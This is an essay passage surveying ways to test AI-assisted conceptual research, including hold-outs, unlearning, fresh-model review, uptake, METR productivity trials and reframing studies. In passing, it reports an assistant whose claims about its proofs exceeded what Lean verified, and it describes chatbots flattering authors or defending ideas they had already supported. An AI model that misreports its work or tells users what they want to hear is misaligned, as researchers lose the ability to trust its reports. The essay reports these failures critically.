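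Programs that work from experimental data avoid the problem of old texts, but their designers can still steer them. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that starts with no knowledge of physics, forms its own concepts from a set of experiments, and has rediscovered Newton's second law and law of gravitation. However, the system states its laws in a special language for physics, which may make Newton's laws easier to find. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raised this worry about earlier systems, because their builders knew what they were looking for and even the choice of how to represent the data could point towards it.

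Historical models can't yet settle much about conceptual ability, because leakage makes a success hard to trust and scarce data makes a failure hard to interpret. The models may improve with more data, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. They also list Turing's 1936 paper among the discoveries that a model with a 1930 cutoff might be asked to make. It would be a particularly good test of conceptual work, since Turing needed no new experiments.

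### Cheaper hold-outs

Testers can also use an ordinary modern model and hide only recent work. They usually block it from searching for papers published after a cutoff date, but this doesn't remove what it learned in training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about ten papers from after the cutoff and found no reliable recall. It still treats hidden memory as a limitation, because a model might use an idea from a paper even if it can't describe that paper when asked.

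Memory can have a large effect on results. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that research agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, and concludes that good results on older papers may often only look like discovery. Newer papers may also differ in difficulty, so the gap may not be due to memory alone.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This method is inexpensive and suits conceptual problems well. For example, a tester could describe Turing's clerk without mentioning computers or algorithms. But the model has still read about the discovery and may recognise it, as GPT-4o often did with disguised papers.

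A more thorough approach is to make a model forget one idea. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes the following procedure:

1. Choose a result, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List everything that leads to it, including proofs, paraphrases, supporting lemmas and indirect routes. Yang calls this list the "forget-closure".
3. Retrain the model until it has lost everything on the list, and check that it still performs normally on unrelated tasks.
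4. Give it only basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result again.
5. Let a proof checker or a set of test cases decide whether it has succeeded.

One example is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over letters it has already read. A program can check whether the model's new algorithm finds every match and runs fast enough.

Yang's article is a proposal and reports no experiment. The third step may be the hardest, since current methods often suppress knowledge without removing it. The model stops mentioning an idea, but a little more training or a clever prompt brings it back. A tester could then think the model had discovered an idea it had only recalled.

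The second step is difficult in a different way, because an important concept leaves traces in many related ideas and texts. To remove the idea of a Turing machine, a tester would have to remove the lambda calculus, recursive functions and the halting problem, but programming languages, computer manuals and novels about robots also contain traces of it. Leaving these in gives the model a hint, and removing them all more or less amounts to training a historical model. The method works best for results with clear boundaries, such as a single algorithm, but these are the least like conceptual contributions.

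Yang's examples also specify what the model should derive. Re-proving a stated theorem requires deduction, whereas Turing first had to find a definition worth proving theorems about. A test of conceptual work would have to describe the confusion and let the model decide what would resolve it, but then no program could check the answer.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends going beyond tests of rediscovery, because even carefully held-out answers can leak indirectly. It suggests giving a system an unsolved problem and recording the question, the available information, the system's settings and the human contributions before the result is known. This removes the risk that the model has already seen the answer. But the proposal relies on an experiment, an observation or a formal proof to judge the result, and a conceptual question may allow none of these. For such a question,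 an evaluator would need to record in advance the test cases and older problems she will use to judge the result.

### Review by a fresh model

Most people with a new framework can't train a model or recruit forty students, but they can ask another chatbot. In September 2025 a LessWrong user called eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people who believe that they have made a discovery with an AI's help. It responds to a common pattern, in which a long conversation with a chatbot convinces someone that a vague theory is a breakthrough. The first step is a review by a model that has not taken part:

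1. Choose a leading model that has never discussed the idea. Use a new account, or turn off memory and personalisation.
2. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
3. Attach a document with the main claims and evidence, without revealing who wrote it. Models tend to reassure people about their own work.
4. Ask for a short summary and a critical analysis. The suggested prompt asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether the author may have fooled themselves. It also tells the model to keep several hypotheses in mind and give each a probability.
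5. Do not take the criticism back to the first model, which may explain it away. Keep the conversation with the second model short too, since it may start to agree once it sees what the user wants.

In a second step, the author states a testable, quantitative hypothesis, publishes its predictions and the planned analysis, and then runs the experiment. The author should wait until after the experiment to write the shortest possible account of the idea and ask other people for comments.

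The first step takes minutes and removes two sources of bias, the model's tendencies to please the author and to defend an idea it has already supported. It should be good at catching algebra mistakes, undefined terms and well-known ideas under new names. But the guide doesn't report any test of how often the procedure gives the right answer, and other evidence suggests that the reviewer can both miss real flaws and raise false objections. All the models that Oppenheim tried missed the flaw in GPT-5's criterion. A reviewer that has to be hostile will also find fault with good work, such as Turing's paper. In the Counterexample Game, where models were instructed to find faults, people rejected about two-thirds of their objections.

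An evaluator can partly correct for this by giving the same model a few other documents in the same format, such as a sound but little-known framework and a deliberately empty one. If the reviews all sound alike, they contain little information. She should also decide in advance how many reviews to request. If each model independently has a 20% chance of approving an empty framework, asking ten models gives an 89% chance of at least one approval.

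The second step is less useful for conceptual work. One commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no new hypothesis or experiment, such as finding a simpler theory with the same predictions. He preferred to ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had fooled themselves would treat any exception as permission to skip the test. Both have a point. A framework for agency may make no measurable prediction, but its author can still try to list the cases it classifies differently from existing accounts, and the attempt is often enough to show that there are none.

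### Later uptake

The oldest test is to wait and see whether other people adopt the idea. A concept that researchers in several fields still use after thirty years has passed many small transfer tests. Adoption is also hard for the author to control, and it can reveal fruitfulness that nobody foresaw, as Matiyasevich's theorem did for Turing's concept of computability.

Uptake by other researchers is a slow test of a new concept, even when the evidence is good. Many physicists kept believing in the aether after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the aether become shorter, which would cancel the signal the experiment was designed to detect. A count of supporters in 1890 would have favored the aether. Conceptual arguments rarely have an experiment to support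 them, so researchers may take even longer to adopt them.

Adoption also depends on more than quality. Information theory spread through psychology partly because it was fashionable, while Thurston's sound work on foliations drove other mathematicians away from the field. Measuring adoption by citations makes the problem worse, because a paper can be cited for being easy to mention or for being wrong in an interesting way. AI assistants that write papers could distort citation counts further if they tend to cite the same few frameworks.

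Some researchers use faster substitutes. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a collection of 400 AI-generated proposals that each contained a contribution missing from the earlier literature but present in later papers. A match shows that other researchers found the idea worth pursuing, and checking for one takes months instead of decades. However, this test favours ideas that other researchers were already close to. A concept as unexpected as Turing's would probably have no match within a few months, so the test could not distinguish it from nonsense.

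*DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which compares AI-generated hypotheses with later publications, warns that a match does not imply that the later researchers had seen the hypothesis or been influenced by it. This hardly matters for judging an idea, and independent discovery may even be better evidence than adoption, as it was when Post independently described nearly the same machine as Turing. But two research groups that use similar AI models are not fully independent.

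### Cost, delay and what each test can catch

The costs and delays in the table are rough estimates for a single concept or, for the hold-outs, a single breakthrough. The hold-outs evaluate the assistant, so they can't show that a particular new concept is empty.

| Test | Cost | Delay | Emptiness it can catch | Tried on AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | low | hours | definitions that cover too much or too little | yes, by Drucker and Mahowald |
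| Cases chosen in advance | low | days | definitions that track the wrong property, or cover everything or nothing | only informally and after the fact, by Oppenheim |
| Prediction and transfer | moderate to high | weeks to months | new names for old problems, and frameworks that only their author can apply | isolated examples; controlled version only proposed |
| Historical model | very high | months | none directly | yes, in early trials such as Hla's |
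| Puzzle without the usual terms | low | days | none directly | yes, by Mishra and colleagues |
| Scrubbed concept | high | months | none directly | no, proposed by Yang |
| Review by a fresh model | very low | minutes | undefined terms, familiar ideas under new names, some hidden assumptions | yes, informally |
| Later uptake | low | years to decades | concepts that lead nowhere, unless they are fashionable | only through faster substitutes, such as matches with later papers |

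## Do researchers understand more after working with an AI assistant?

Tests of a concept can't show how working with an assistant changed the researcher's understanding. Suppose a researcher asks what makes something an agent, and the assistant proposes a definition that includes thermostats. She rejects it, and while working out why, she realises that she had really been asking which systems deserve blame. A second researcher reads an elegant summary of the same debate and agrees with every sentence, but when a colleague asks her whether bacteria are agents, she is as unsure as before. Someone who graded only the two texts would prefer the summary, although the bad definition helped more.

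The easiest way to measure the effect is to ask both researchers whether they feel less confused. But people often misjudge how well they understand something, so they can feel less confused without having reached deconfusion in Soares's sense.

### Why feeling helped is weak evidence

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation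 the illusion of explanatory depth.

Other people's knowledge can strengthen the illusion of understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cite an experiment in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. People who search the internet for explanations also overestimate what they know, as do students who answer test questions with an AI's help. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who treat AI as a trusted colleague will "produce more but understand less". Their article is an argument, and these experiments did not test researchers working on their own problems, so they indicate a risk but not its size.

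*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists have the same illusions despite their expertise, and that precise mathematical models make the illusions worse. For example, in the 1690s Isaac Newton was asked which is most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that the first is (about 67%, against 62% and 60%), but the reason he gave in words was wrong and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different versions of the problem.

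Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that formal modelling is a good way to expose such illusions. Both sides can be right. A researcher who builds a model herself has to supply every step, so she discovers which ones she can't justify. If an assistant supplies the steps, she may get a precise result without discovering this.

### METR's trial with software developers

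People can misjudge an assistant's help even when they only have to judge how long tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers chose real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

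| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought AI had reduced the time to 80 minutes, when it had actually increased it to 119. The measured figure came from their own records of the time they spent on each task. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken under the other condition. A researcher who says an assistant helped her understand a problem also has to imagine what she would have understood without it, and she has no measurement like the recorded times to check her answer against.

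The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

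METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

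The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, and large open-ended ones that were hard to describe neatly. Conceptual problems are nearly always open-ended, so a trial that lets people choose their own tasks could easily include none.

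In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as productive when asked about the value of their work. The two can differ because AI makes some low-value tasks quick, such as building an interactive data display that a project hardly needs. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

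### What people working on conceptual problems report

*What comes with cheap math?* is a detailed account of conceptual research with an assistant. The writer and a collaborator, Anson Berns, spent about two months using mainly Claude Opus 4.8 to study when people can justifiably trust an AI. They modeled both the people and the AI using MIRI's theory of logical induction. Claude checked the proofs in Lean. The writer did not read the Lean files, but questioned the assistant about them and studied the proofs in ordinary mathematical language. This repeatedly revealed large gaps between what the assistant had claimed and what Lean had verified.

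The writer could not say whether AI had sped up the work, because their attention had shifted from the mathematics to the intuitions behind it. But Claude had become capable enough that it felt possible to "just keep going and keep making progress". By the time of the post, the writer had spent a couple of weeks going back over the results to understand them, and expected to need at least two more to write a draft by hand. The writer calls this backlog "intellectual debt". Clearing it means checking that the Lean proofs match the written explanations, the explanations match the intuitions, and the intuitions match reality. An impressive mathematical model used to suggest that its author had thought hard about the subject, but the writer warns that this is no longer a safe assumption, even about the writer's own models.

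*What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion of AI use in the mathematical study of agency and related concepts, gives a less favourable account. One researcher writes that a colleague tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. By this account, the models are very good search engines and occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they are "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that don't make sense together. When someone later asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the answer was that they were better at what earlier models could already do, but that it was too early to judge them on new theory.

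Such accounts are good evidence for specific events. If a researcher compares a claim with a Lean file and finds a gap, the gap exists whatever her opinion of AI. The accounts also suggest what to measure, such as how long people need to understand results they already have. They are much weaker evidence about whether the assistant increased anyone's understanding, because the writers did not do the same work without it. The feeling of steady progress is especially hard to interpret, since the writers would probably have felt it whether their understanding was real or illusory. The two accounts also differ in the models, the problems and probably the writers' standards, so their disagreement doesn't show which is typical.

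### Do assistants help people reframe a problem?

Designers often make progress by changing what they take a problem to be. If office workers complain about a slow lift, for example, a designer might treat the problem as the boredom of waiting and make the waiting area more pleasant. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 280 people with design experience to reframe a problem alone or with GPT-4o. Some of those with the model saw only finished frames, some followed structured steps, and some chatted freely. Fifteen of the more expert participants then rated the frames.

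Using the model made no significant difference to how novel or useful the frames were. Participants nevertheless gave it average scores between 61 and 65 on a 100-point index of creative support, where 50 to 90 counts as good. One said, "I didn't have to think very hard since the AI did everything". The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one, so Shin and colleagues' conclusion of "no benefit" is too strong.

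They also conclude that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. Among people who used it, experts' frames were 12.5% more novel than novices', a significant difference. But only 18 experts worked without the model, too few to show whether the gap was smaller among people who didn't use it.

Shin and colleagues suggest that bad frames could still be useful, because a designer may learn what makes a problem hard by seeing why the frames fail. This happened to the researcher with the thermostat definition. Shin and colleagues' experiment did not test the idea, because it scored the frames that people submitted and did not measure what people had learned.

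For *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?*, Sood, Wan and colleagues asked seven research students to each write three open questions from their own work. Each student received 27 AI-generated answers and rated their three favourites, which fell roughly into two types. "Reinforcing" answers cleared up the students' thinking and made them feel they were on the right track, while "reorienting" answers taught them something new, challenged their approach or made an unexpected connection. One student said that an answer had "crystallised" ideas she could not yet put into words.

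Five of the seven students said their favourite answers made them rethink their questions to some extent. Distinguishing answers that reinforce a student's thinking from those that reframe it is useful for an evaluator, because a single helpfulness rating would mix the two. But a reinforcing answer would get the same ratings whether it had clarified a good idea or made a confused one sound better. Sood and colleagues leave open whether any real reframing followed. The student whose reading was most philosophical was also the least impressed, complaining that the AI misread the papers and forced connections between them. This is only one student, and the study used a single modest model, GPT-oss-120b.

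The historian Dan Cohen thinks chatbots have the wrong design for this work because they mostly answer questions (*Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, 2026). His example is Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the small inlets, and the question led to fractal geometry. Cohen doubts that an AI trained on everything written before then would have become curious about the question. He suggests tools that show researchers what they were not looking for, such as sources an ordinary search would miss. A test of such a tool would have to record whether people's questions changed, because even a very accurate answer to the old question might not help.

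### More papers on fewer topics

An assistant could also help individual researchers while the field as a whole learns less. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to search 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences for signs of AI use. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

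Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in an abstract space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Scientists seemed to use AI mainly where data were plentiful, while funding and a topic's popularity hardly mattered.

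Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Successful scientists may adopt AI earlier, although the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers. The claim that science has narrowed is less secure. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and papers that share a method often resemble one another, so this small group could cover fewer topics without anyone having abandoned the other topics. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning for analysing data, and the results for language models are preliminary.

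Still, the incentives are worrying for areas with little data. Hao and colleagues expect questions about the origins of natural phenomena to suffer, because the data are necessarily limited. Conceptual questions, such as what agency or fairness is, often have no data. Fewer researchers may choose to study them if AI brings more papers and citations to people who work on data-rich problems. Messeri and Crockett add that scientists could fail to notice this shift, because they may mistake the hypotheses AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing.

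Language models could have the opposite effect, because they can write about agency without a dataset. There might then be more conceptual papers but still few careful readers. Hao and colleagues left out philosophy, mathematics and computer science, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

### A trial that would measure understanding

A better trial would test what researchers can do once the assistant is gone. It would resemble a transfer test, except that one group would have an assistant instead of a new framework. For the question of what makes something an agent, it could work like this:

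1. The organisers recruit people who can do conceptual research, give them a short test, and have them rate their own understanding.
2. They randomly assign each person to work on the question for two weeks with or without the assistant. Both groups get the same literature and the same time.
3. They then take the assistant away and give everyone new hard cases. Some have verdicts that several experts agreed on in advance, and others are puzzles with known solutions.
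4. Each participant explains the problem to a critic who raises prepared objections and does not know who had the assistant.
5. Three months later, everyone gets another set of cases, again without the assistant. The organisers also ask whether the participants' research questions have changed.

The organisers should randomise people rather than tasks, because someone who has learned a distinction from an assistant can't forget it for the next task. METR notes that randomising people prevents them from holding back particular tasks but makes enthusiasts more likely to refuse to take part. Short, well-paid sessions would help reduce refusals. The analysis should count people in their assigned group even if they didn't follow the instructions.

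The critic should score the explanation, not whether the participant loses confidence. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. A drop in a participant's self-rating may therefore reflect general humility instead of a gap in her understanding of agency. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because comparing them with the critic's scores would show whether the assistant makes people overconfident.

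Noisy grading would make the trial expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / (d²r)

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and r is the reliability of the scores. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the trial would need 63 people per group if the scores were perfectly reliable. If each critic's scores were only as reliable as a single NIH grant reviewer's (0.34), it would need about 185. Averaging the scores of three such critics would raise the reliability to 0.61 and reduce the number to about 103.

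The assisted group might do better only while it had the assistant. That could be good enough for a programmer who will always have the tool, but it would be more worrying for a conceptual question, because the researcher needs to understand the subject to judge the assistant's next answer. A delayed test matters because understanding can change after the conversation. Researchers may forget within weeks a distinction that seemed clear at the time, or they may later change their question because of a challenge that at first only confused them.

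The experiment by Shin and colleagues had some of these parts: random assignment, a comparison group and raters. Its task, reframing a design problem, is fairly close to conceptual work. But people spent only 20 to 30 minutes on it on average, and nobody tested them afterwards without the model. Sood and colleagues had researchers work on their own open questions, but they had no comparison group and left long-term follow-up to future work. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full trial on conceptual research.
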